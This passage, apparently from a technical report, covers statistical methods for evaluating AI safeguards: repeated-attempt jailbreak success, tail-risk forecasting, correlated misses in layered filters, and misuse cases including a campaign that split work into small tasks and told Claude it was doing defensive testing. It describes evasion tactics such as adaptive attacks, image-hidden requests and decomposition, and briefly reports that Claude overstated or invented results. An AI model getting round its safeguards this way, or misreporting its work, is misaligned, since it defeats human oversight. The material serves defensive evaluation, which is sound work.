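Some changes came from the grader. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the grader labelled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of those requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one of 643 requests. The models' answers to other requests varied even at this setting, probably because of tiny differences in how graphics chips do arithmetic.

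Instability also varied by topic. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89.3% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Much of the instability came from requests for song lyrics and similar texts, so an average over all topics would misleadingly suggest some instability on dangerous requests generally.

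When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request 20 times, the label of a single answer matched the majority label for 92.5% of requests. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, which raises agreement to about 95%. That is sensible for measuring how the model usually behaves, but an attacker who can retry needs only one harmful answer. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, three samples will include no compliant answer about 86% of the time.

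Larsen also estimates how many attempts such an attacker would need. Among the 454 request-model pairs with at least one compliant answer (13% of all pairs), the median was two. The calculation leaves out every pair with no compliance in 20 attempts, although 20 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%. The median therefore applies only to the easy requests. If testers published the number of successes and attempts for every request, readers could see both groups.

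An AI agent's inconsistency can matter even when nobody is trying to trick it. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a comment by Princeton researchers, gives the example of an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. A customer who was refused could ask again.

### Success over many attempts

If each attempt at a request has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

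1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose every harmful request has a *p* of 1%. After 100 attempts at each, an attacker succeeds with about 63% of the requests. Now suppose that a tenth of the requests have a *p* of 10% and the rest have a *p* of zero. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each, the attacker succeeds with only 10% of the requests.

Whenever requests differ in how easily they yield, the average overstates how many will eventually yield and understates the danger for the weak ones. In the second system, a request from the weak tenth has a 65% chance of yielding within ten attempts, compared with under 10% for any request in the first. The developer of the second system could look for what the weak requests have in common and fix that, while the first system needs a better safeguard throughout.

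CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 in which its staff tried prompt injections on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a group of five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25, so the rates clearly differed between tasks. If all five tasks had shared the 57% rate, the chance of failing 25 times in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the average after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. Four tasks at 71% and one that never worked would produce both averages, although other combinations would too.

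CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the harms differ widely. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. The success rate also depended on which attacks were used, not just on how often they were repeated. In another comparison, attacks that CAISI and UK testers had developed for this model raised the rate from 11% to 81%.

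Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario, that chance would be about 0.6%, and 100 attempts would succeed in about 45% of scenarios. If 8.5% of scenarios were easy and the rest impossible, 100 attempts would still succeed in only 8.5%. The result for 15 attempts is consistent with both cases. A curve showing the share of scenarios in which an attack had succeeded after one attempt, two attempts and so on would at least narrow the possibilities.

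When attackers make a very large number of attempts, at least one success is almost inevitable. Gray Swan also ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Dziemian (2026) reports for the company that no model was immune. Each model faced about 21,000 attempts on average. With that many attempts, a model that fails once in 10,000 has an 88% chance of failing at least once. "No model was immune" is therefore a much weaker finding than it sounds, and the attack success rate for each model is more useful.

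A tester who has made *n* attempts at each request can draw the curve without further tests. If *c* of the attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two successes in 100 attempts, for example, ten attempts have about a 19% chance. Averaging this over all the requests gives one point on the curve.

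Each point also needs a confidence interval, whose width depends mainly on the number of requests. If 10 of 100 requests succeed within 100 attempts each, the 95% interval for the share of similar requests that would succeed runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Although the test involved 10,000 attempts, more attempts on the same 100 requests would add little information about other requests.

### Why the hardest requests take so long to yield

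Between the two extremes, where all requests share one rate or most have a rate of zero, success rates can vary smoothly from request to request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution. This is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and two numbers, *α* and *β*, determine the shape. The density at *p* is

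*p*^(*α* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1) / B(*α*, *β*)

where B(*α*, *β*) is the constant that makes the total area equal to 1.

A request with success rate *p* survives *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Multiplying this by the density adds *k* to the exponent of (1 − *p*), so the product has the same form as before, with *β* + *k* in place of *β*. Its total area gives the average share of requests that survive:

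B(*α*, *β* + *k*) / B(*α*, *β*) = [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × [Γ(*β* + *k*) / Γ(*α* + *β* + *k*)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When *k* is large, the last ratio is close to *k*^(−*α*). The share of requests that have yielded is therefore approximately

1 − *C* × *k*^(−*α*)

with *C* = Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*). The surviving share follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor. The reason is that the requests that survive *k* attempts are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/*k*, and under a beta distribution their share shrinks in proportion to (1/*k*)^*α*.

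With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, the average success rate on one attempt is about 9%. About 26% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts, and about 11% after 1,000. If every request had the average rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would still be unsuccessful after 100 attempts. The unsuccessful share falls faster when *α* is larger. Feng and colleagues state the reverse at one point, but their formulas imply this result.

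They use the power law to forecast the results of long attacks from short tests. If a share *A* of requests has yielded after *n* attempts, the forecast for *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *A*) × (*n* / *N*)^*α*

They tested it with 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests for which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula, was off by 12.04 points. It underestimates success because it assumes that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never have one.

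In one case, attacks succeeded on 75.2% of requests within 1,000 attempts, compared with forecasts of 74.3% from the new method and 63.4% from the simpler one. The new method's largest error was about 6 percentage points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who saw only first-attempt success rates would misjudge which attack to worry about more.

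These forecasts assume that the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts and isn't banned before finishing. The values of *α* and *β* apply only to the set of requests, attack, model and grader used to fit them, so testers have to fit them again when any of these changes. The beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast approaches 100% with enough attempts, which would be wrong for a system on which most requests never succeed. The models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are also much less capable than today's best.

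Feng and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts only for uncertainty in *α*. They treat the measured share *A* as exact and assume that the beta distribution fits, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Mistakes by the grader can also build up over many attempts. Suppose a safeguard never fails, but the grader randomly marks one answer in 1,000 as harmful. After 1,000 attempts at each request, about 63% of the requests would appear to have succeeded at least once. The grader FAR.AI used for its leaderboard had a much higher error rate, wrongly flagging 2.3% of failed attacks, although some of those errors may recur on the same kinds of answer instead of falling at random. Testers who publish attempt curves should have people check the successes, especially for requests that succeeded only once in hundreds of attempts.

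### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Attackers may also vary the request, and a popular service receives far more messages than any test includes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request in a small sample will produce a particular harmful output, then uses these estimates to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of requests. Most of the estimated probabilities are tiny, but they still provide information when a pass-or-fail test would record no failures.

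The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs and lows. *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to the score −ln(−ln *p*), then fit a straight line relating the sample's ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. They extend the line to forecast *Q*(*n*) for larger *n*. Because the line is straight, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

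For example, suppose the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The logarithm of the success rate has shrunk by a third in magnitude. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed about 4.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole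 sample.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one specific sentence, because the researchers could calculate that directly. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The overall risk can be high even if each request is very unlikely to draw a harmful answer, so a developer who looks only for individually dangerous requests can miss it. If 100,000 requests each independently have a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

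These forecasts account for larger numbers of requests, but Jones and colleagues assume that later traffic comes from the same source as the test sample and that attackers don't adapt. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size, and popular services receive many more requests than that. A forecast based on the ten highest scores could change considerably with another sample, so a developer should repeat it on several samples and publish the range.

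Estimating the small probabilities can itself take many samples. If a request draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with a technique called importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and give each a weight:

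weight = probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version gives an answer 5,000 times as often as the real model, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. It works best for developers, because a tester with black-box access can't create the unsafe version or calculate the weights. It can also miss kinds of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives.

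### Risk scores for answers a model might have given

An attack success rate, even one based on many samples, doesn't show how close a model came to answering differently. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing evaluations for reducing performance to this rate and overlooking whether results stay stable across runs. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes a continuous score that covers some of the answers a model could have given.

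They take the 100 most likely first tokens of the model's answer. For each one, they make the model begin with that token, let it finish the answer 100 times, and use the share of answers that a grader judges harmful as the risk score for that opening. For three open-weight models and 100 harmful requests, they then look at the cases where the most likely opening led to no harmful answers in 100 samples.

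| Model | Requests with a safe likeliest opening that also had a high-risk opening |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 34.5% |

An opening counts as high-risk if at least half of the answers that follow it are harmful. These percentages show how often the top 100 openings include at least one high-risk opening, regardless of how likely the model is to choose it. For plain requests to Gemma 4, the average risk over the 100 openings was 14.2% when Zhou and Wang counted them equally and 3.5% when they weighted each one by its probability in ordinary use.

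The relevant average depends on the attacker's access. The weighted score is close to an ordinary attack success rate, and it suits an attacker who can only type into a chat window and take whatever answer comes. Someone who runs an open-weight model can choose how its answer begins, so the high-risk openings matter more, even if the model would rarely produce them on its own. An evaluator should report both averages and state who could control the opening.

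The scores can also help a developer judge whether a model has safer answers available. Zhou and Wang lowered the probability of risky openings and measured the risk again under nine kinds of attack. The average weighted risk fell from 7.9% to 1.0% for Qwen3.8, but only from 46.8% to 23.4% for Gemma 3. Under the strongest attack on each request, about 40% of Qwen3.8's openings were high-risk, compared with 93% of Gemma 3's, so few safe openings remained for Gemma 3. They present this adjustment as a diagnostic, not as a safeguard for real products.

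The measurement requires up to 10,000 answers per request, too many for most large benchmarks. It also relies on one grader, Qwen3.8 27B, which judged its own answers as well as those of the other two models. It covers only the first token, although a model can begin an answer safely and become harmful later. Zhou and Wang suggest taking fewer samples for openings whose risk is already clear. A developer could also reserve the full measurement for the few requests where a harmful answer would do the most damage.

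## How safeguards fail when they are used together

Knowing one safeguard's thresholds and randomness in full doesn't show how much protection it adds to the others. The usual argument for layering safeguards, as given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests would jointly miss 1%, and a third such filter would reduce that to 0.1%. The same text notes that people who recommend layers don't say how much protection each one adds.

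### Why multiplying miss rates assumes independence

Two filters' misses are independent if learning that one filter missed a request doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the general case. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates on the same set of harmful requests, and *r* is the correlation between the misses,

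share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This follows from scoring each filter 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both filters miss, so its average is the share that both miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

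When each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the square root is 0.09. If *r* is 0, they jointly miss 1%. If *r* is 0.5, they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The table shows how this correlation would affect the results for 1,000 harmful requests.

| | Filter B catches | Filter B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A catches | 855 | 45 |
| Filter A misses | 45 | 55 |

Filter B catches 90% of all the requests but only 45% of those that filter A misses. Adding filter B is useful because it reduces the number that get through from 100 to 55, but multiplying the two filters' miss rates would give 10.

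The error is proportionally larger for better filters. Two filters that each miss 1%, with the same correlation of 0.5, jointly miss about 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% that multiplying their miss rates gives.

Two filters' misses can also overlap completely despite a low correlation if their miss rates differ. If one filter misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.30. At that value, the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

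Correlations between pairs of filters aren't enough to determine how many requests get past three or more filters. Suppose three filters each miss half of the requests, and the misses of every pair are independent. If the third filter misses exactly the requests on which the other two agree, 25% of requests get past all three. If it misses exactly those on which they disagree, no request does. Multiplying the three miss rates gives 12.5% in both cases.

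Filters that share no design features can still miss the same requests, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are obscure, and each of two filters misses 55% of the obscure ones and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the filters err independently within each group, both miss about 3.3% of harmful requests, compared with the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

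### Overlap between filters for agents' actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) directly measured how often filters miss the same actions. The five filters check an AI agent's proposed action before it runs, and the test included 560 actions they should have blocked. One filter was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges.

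Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

These results suggest that combining different kinds of filter helps more than adding another filter of the same kind. Yang added a judge from another company, DeepSeek, but its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as theirs did with each other. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals and classifiers separately, but only a count of the requests that both miss would show whether this has reduced their overlap.

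Yang had too little data to rule out a moderate correlation between the rules and the judges, and so doesn't claim that they are independent. On a set of commands collected by another team, the rules and judges were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud services and similar topics, which the rules weren't designed to cover. Nobody in the study adapted an attack to the filters, although someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

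A filter's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much protection it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting only outright blocks as catches. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, so a developer already using three judges would have gained no protection by adding them.

The miss rate also depended on what counted as a catch. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The right figure depends on whether the company using the filter has people to review the referred actions.

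### Three ways to define failing together

All of Yang's filters judged the same actions. An adaptive attacker uses different wording against each safeguard, which complicates the measurement. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that researchers often confuse.

| Quantity | How the tester measures it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviours | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it | Whether the attacker can get the same kinds of harmful help past both |
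| Shared missed inputs | Send identical prompts to each safeguard | Whether both miss the same text |
| Defeat of the assembled system | Attack all the safeguards together | How often harmful help gets through |

The formula for joint misses applies only when both filters are tested on the same inputs. Suppose an attacker can get each forbidden answer past filter A with one wording and past filter B with another, but each filter catches the wording that defeats the other. Every behaviour would count as vulnerable under each filter alone, but a system that uses both filters would block all of these prompts.

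Alotaibi and Ahmed applied seven safeguards to each of two open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and the more cautious Llama 2 7B Chat. Two were filters that look for statistically unusual text. A third was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers. Two more were probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. The last two were a system prompt that encourages refusal and a vote over altered copies of the request, like SmoothLLM. For 100 harmful requests, an automated search adapted its prompts to each safeguard, and the researchers ran every search three times.

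They also ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The search involves chance, so the runs didn't succeed on exactly the same requests, but the correlation between runs averaged 0.62. Since there was no safeguard to cause it, this correlation shows how much agreement to expect simply because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs exceeded 0.62, the correlation between attack successes in two runs against the bare model. They exceeded it by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore found no pair whose failures were detectably more correlated than attack successes in two runs against the bare model. The guard model's correlations were much lower, but it blocked so many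 attacks that its results hardly varied.

Given this negative result, the experiment can't attribute the overlap to similarities between particular safeguards. The result doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, since a correlation near 0.6 is far from zero. The two probes had the highest correlation, and without the control, a reader might have concluded that they miss the same attacks because both use Vicuna's activations. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how easily Vicuna without safeguards complied with each request, 71% of the average correlation among these pairs disappeared.

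The control needs several runs. After two runs against Vicuna, no pair exceeded the control's average, but a third run lowered that average enough that five pairs slightly exceeded it. For Llama 2, the control's three estimates were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which varied too much to be a basis for comparison.

In the test on shared inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 prompts from the searches to every safeguard around Vicuna. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any prompts, so the attacker received the same answers unprotected Vicuna would have given. Two more changed the answer to 30 prompts or fewer. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend sending the same prompts to the unprotected model, which distinguishes safeguards that share a weakness from safeguards that do nothing.

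A high block rate doesn't guarantee that a safeguard adds protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. The pattern of successful attacks was almost the same as with no safeguard (correlation 0.965).

### What changed when the safeguards were assembled

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked Vicuna with all seven safeguards in place. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% with the guard model alone, a difference too small to interpret. They repeated the test without the guard model to see what the other six contributed.

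The attack succeeded on 65% to 75% of requests against each of the six safeguards alone. Multiplying the six rates gives 14% for the combined system, but the measured rate was 57%. The estimate is too low partly because each individual rate already includes Vicuna's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times.

A better estimate counts only the requests for which the attack had defeated every safeguard separately. This gave 47%, still 10 points too low. The attack succeeded less often against the six safeguards together than against the best one alone, where it succeeded 65% of the time. In four tests of just two safeguards, however, the pair did no better than the stronger safeguard alone.

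Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the 10-point gap to interactions between safeguards that separate tests can't detect. Randomness in the search could also explain much of it. Two runs against Vicuna without safeguards, each successful on about 74% of requests and correlated at 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. Requiring success in two separate runs therefore lowers the estimate by about 7 points even with no safeguards to interact. In the four tests of pairs, the estimates were 7 to 9 points too low.

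The figures for harmless requests give clearer evidence of interaction. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless requests. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard alone had caused Vicuna to refuse. This result was the same in all three runs, and luck in the search for attacks can't explain it because these tests involved no search. The system prompt and the altered copies both change what the model receives, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

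The measured false refusal rate of 83% was close to the 81% predicted for independent refusals only because two effects roughly cancelled out. The safeguards tended to refuse the same harmless requests, which lowered the total to 60%, and assembling them raised it to 83%. A developer who compared only the 81% and the 83% might wrongly conclude that the refusals were independent.

A low attack success rate can be misleading if the system also refuses harmless requests. None of 300 attacks succeeded against the assembled system around Llama 2, but the system also refused all 100 harmless requests. Llama 2 refused half of those harmless requests even without any added safeguards.

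### The same safeguards against another attacker

The guard model seemed to be by far the strongest safeguard around Vicuna, reducing attack success from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second automated attacker, a language model that reads each reply and rewrites the request. It succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time.

The second attacker usually tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the original search, so a larger budget can't explain its success. It did worse than the original search against bare Vicuna and every other safeguard, probably because of its smaller budget. A developer who tested with only one of these attackers would have ranked the guard model differently depending on which one they used. Any estimate for an assembled system that used the 3% would also have understated the second attacker's success.

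Comparing pairs of safeguards gave the same result as before. Two runs of the second attacker against bare Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.30. Only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model had a higher correlation, and the difference of 0.03 was much smaller than the variation between runs.

The middle-layer probe did even worse under attack. On ordinary harmful and harmless requests it had an AUC of 0.93, and at its chosen threshold it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the original search produced for Vicuna, because the search had pushed every score below the threshold. The early-layer probe was better at telling apart two collections of harmless text (AUC 0.87) than harmful and harmless requests (0.64), so it was largely detecting topics.

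The overlap between safeguards in a current commercial system could be larger or smaller than in Vicuna or Llama 2. Both are older models with about seven billion parameters each and are far less capable than current assistants, and the study covers only attacks in a single message. The results also varied between the two models, as differences in how easily requests succeeded explained 71% of the average correlation for Vicuna but only 34% for Llama 2.

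Repeating the study on a stronger system would also be difficult. A safeguard that never fails during a test has no misses to correlate with another's, so testers would need many more attempts or better attackers to learn whether the two miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider this an open problem. Their percentages may not apply to newer models, but their reasons for running a control and attacking the assembled system still do.

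### Which component produced the refusal

A refusal rate for a protected model combines what the filter blocks with what the model declines by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. In their test system, a blocked request never reaches the model, and the user gets a fixed message. Counting exact copies of that message gives the filter's blocks, and a grader then counts the model's refusals among the remaining answers:

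filter's share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals)

One experiment tested a single text filter, WildGuard, with two open models, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, on the same 100 harmful requests. Only the text that the filter received changed.

| What the filter received | Filter blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals per 100 requests | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
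| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% figure can't occur in a real product because it depends on the evaluator giving the filter the original request, which the attacker has hidden from it. Giving the filter that request lowered the measured attack success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%. Zhang and colleagues found that test software often stores the original request alongside the attacker's version, which makes this mistake easy, but they didn't identify a published result that it had inflated.

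In practice, a filter can block 0% of requests, and the overall refusal rate may not show it. When the request was in an image, InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 requests with a text-only filter and all 100 with a filter that reads images. The model itself made all 91 refusals in the first case because the text-only filter blocked nothing, while the filter that reads images blocked 99 of the 100 requests.

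The difference between the filters became clear with Pixtral, which refuses less often. Attacks in images succeeded 60% of the time without a filter, about as often with text-only filters, and 2% of the time with the filter that reads images. A company that had tested its text-only filter with InternVL3, then switched to Pixtral and kept the same filter, would have lost most of its protection.

The filter's share also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused a blocked request anyway. To measure that, a tester has to compare the system with and without the filter. When WildGuard read the disguised requests as sent, it blocked 28 to 30% of them but reduced the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points. Many of the blocked attacks would probably have failed without the filter.

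### When adding layers helps

The strongest evidence for layering comes from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, in which Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of 15 safeguards. They measured how much each combination reduced the success of five attacks, which they chose from a set of 19, against Vicuna and GPT-3.5. One input filter reduced attack success by 54.0%, another by 79.9%, and the two together by 86.7%.

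They also combined two input filters, which reduced attack success by 82.3%, with two output filters, which reduced it by 83.7%. All four together reduced it by 94.6%. Multiplying the shares that each pair let through would predict a 97.1% reduction, so about twice as much got through as predicted. The prediction is rough because these percentages are averages over several attacks and two models. The four filters still let through less than a third of what either pair did alone.

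Luo and Han's three recommended combinations also reduced attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations blocked 7% to 8% of 250 harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, while a lighter pair of input filters blocked 1.2%.

These results are more encouraging than Alotaibi and Ahmed's, partly because the attackers were weaker. Luo and Han selected attacks that worked well on unprotected models and didn't adapt them to the safeguards. Their filters also caught many of these attacks even when used alone, whereas most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards stopped almost no attacks. Layering can help a great deal when every layer catches something and the attacker doesn't adapt.

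### Testing components and testing the assembled system

What a tester can learn about a layered system depends partly on access. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, distinguish three cases:

- Separable access means that someone can query each safeguard by itself, for example because the company also offers its filter as a separate service.
- Semi-separable access means that they can query only the whole system but can tell which component blocked a request.
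- Inseparable access means that they can query only the whole system and can't tell what blocked a request.

These levels don't depend on whether someone can see the components' weights. McKenzie and colleagues found that layered safeguards that resist existing attacks can still fail against attacks designed for the layered system. OpenAI gave Astra's outside testers at least semi-separable access, so they had more information than an attacker who receives only a generic block message.

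Component tests are most useful for diagnosing why a system fails. Suppose 5.5% of harmful requests get through a system with two filters. If each filter misses 10% and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the developer would look for a filter with different weaknesses. If each misses about 23% independently, the developer would improve both. If one filter has stopped working and the other misses 5.5%, the developer would repair the broken one. The Frontier Model Forum describes component tests that measure a classifier's precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful requests it catches), which would distinguish these cases.

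Ordinary logs from a live system can mislead a developer making this diagnosis, because filter B never receives the requests that filter A blocks. In the example with 1,000 requests, the logs would show filter B catching only 45 of the 100 requests that reached it, although it catches 90% when tested alone. Running both filters on every test request, even after one has blocked it, fills in all four cells of the table and gives the overlap directly.

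Only a test of the assembled system includes the effects of running all its parts together, such as the 23 extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. Such a test can also be black-box. If a tester with an ordinary account sends 1,000 harmful requests to a system with two filters that each miss 10% of them, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 55 requests will get through. The 95% confidence interval will run from about 4% to 7%, which rules out the 1% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. The tester may not know that there are two filters.

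Evaluators make the independence error when they multiply the results for each component as if the components failed independently. An engineer with full access to both filters could make this error as easily as an outsider. Outsiders can avoid it by testing the safeguards together, using methods listed by the Frontier Model Forum such as external red teams and bug bounties.

Results from testing safeguards together still depend on the attacker, as the guard model's 3% and 19% show. These tests also need many trials when the safeguards are strong. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests. Both will miss the same request 0.01% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 0.5% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A test of 300 harmful requests with no failures is compatible with either rate. With 1,000 requests, the correlated pair would almost certainly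 fail at least once, while the independent pair probably wouldn't.

A result from testing the whole system also applies only to the configuration the tester attacked. Replacing a filter or reordering the safeguards creates a different system. Developers can rerun component tests after every small change and save the more expensive attacks on the whole system for releases and major updates. Yang similarly recommends using overlap to choose which safeguards to combine, then testing the combination.

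Sometimes a developer knows only each filter's separate miss rate. If the filters read the same requests and don't affect each other, the share of requests that both miss can't be higher than the better filter's miss rate. If two filters each miss 10%, the developer can claim from these rates alone that at most 10% of similar requests will get past both. To use a lower figure in a risk estimate, the developer needs evidence about how much the filters' misses overlap.

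## What deployed systems reveal about misuse across many requests

Tests of safeguards, even tests of the whole system, usually evaluate each request separately. People who misuse a deployed assistant may need many answers, and the harm may appear only when they combine them. Reports of misuse help show how often this happens, and they describe real attackers rather than ones a tester imagined.

### Three documented cases

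In January 2025 a man detonated a vehicle bomb outside a hotel in Las Vegas. One person died and seven were injured. According to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), while preparing the attack he asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but did not directly ask how to build a bomb. A test that scores answers one at a time would probably accept the answers to all three questions. A filter strict enough to block such questions would also block many from hunters and people planning a party.

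Brown and colleagues treat this as a harmful task divided into harmless-looking parts. But the questions don't show that he divided it on purpose, and he may just have asked whatever he wanted to know next. A search engine could probably have answered them too, so the case is weak evidence that the model made the attack easier. It is better evidence that such misuse is hard to detect, since the questions contained almost nothing a filter could flag.

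The second case comes from a 2025 OpenAI threat report, which described people using language models to apply for jobs under false pretences. They got help with each stage of recruitment, including cover letters and interview questions. A cover letter is harmless whoever asks for it, so a per-request test would count refusing to write one as a false positive. Brown and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had to compare many sequences of requests to recognise the fraud.

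In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the attackers divided their work into small tasks and told its model Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The company noticed suspicious activity in September 2025, investigated for about ten days and banned accounts as it identified them.

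A test that judges each request separately could have passed many of these steps, because security firms do the same things with their clients' permission. Anthropic made a similar point in July 2026 about the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model. Gaining access to a system and developing an exploit are both part of ordinary security work, and only who is doing them, and with whose authorisation, separates legitimate use from harmful use.

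Outside security researchers objected that the espionage report included no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to check it. Some also doubted that AI had done as much of the work on its own as Anthropic claimed, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes overstated or invented its results. These doubts mostly concern the scale of the campaign and how much of it ran without people, and they matter less to whether a safeguard that judges each request separately would have caught it.

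### How a monitor adds up weak signals

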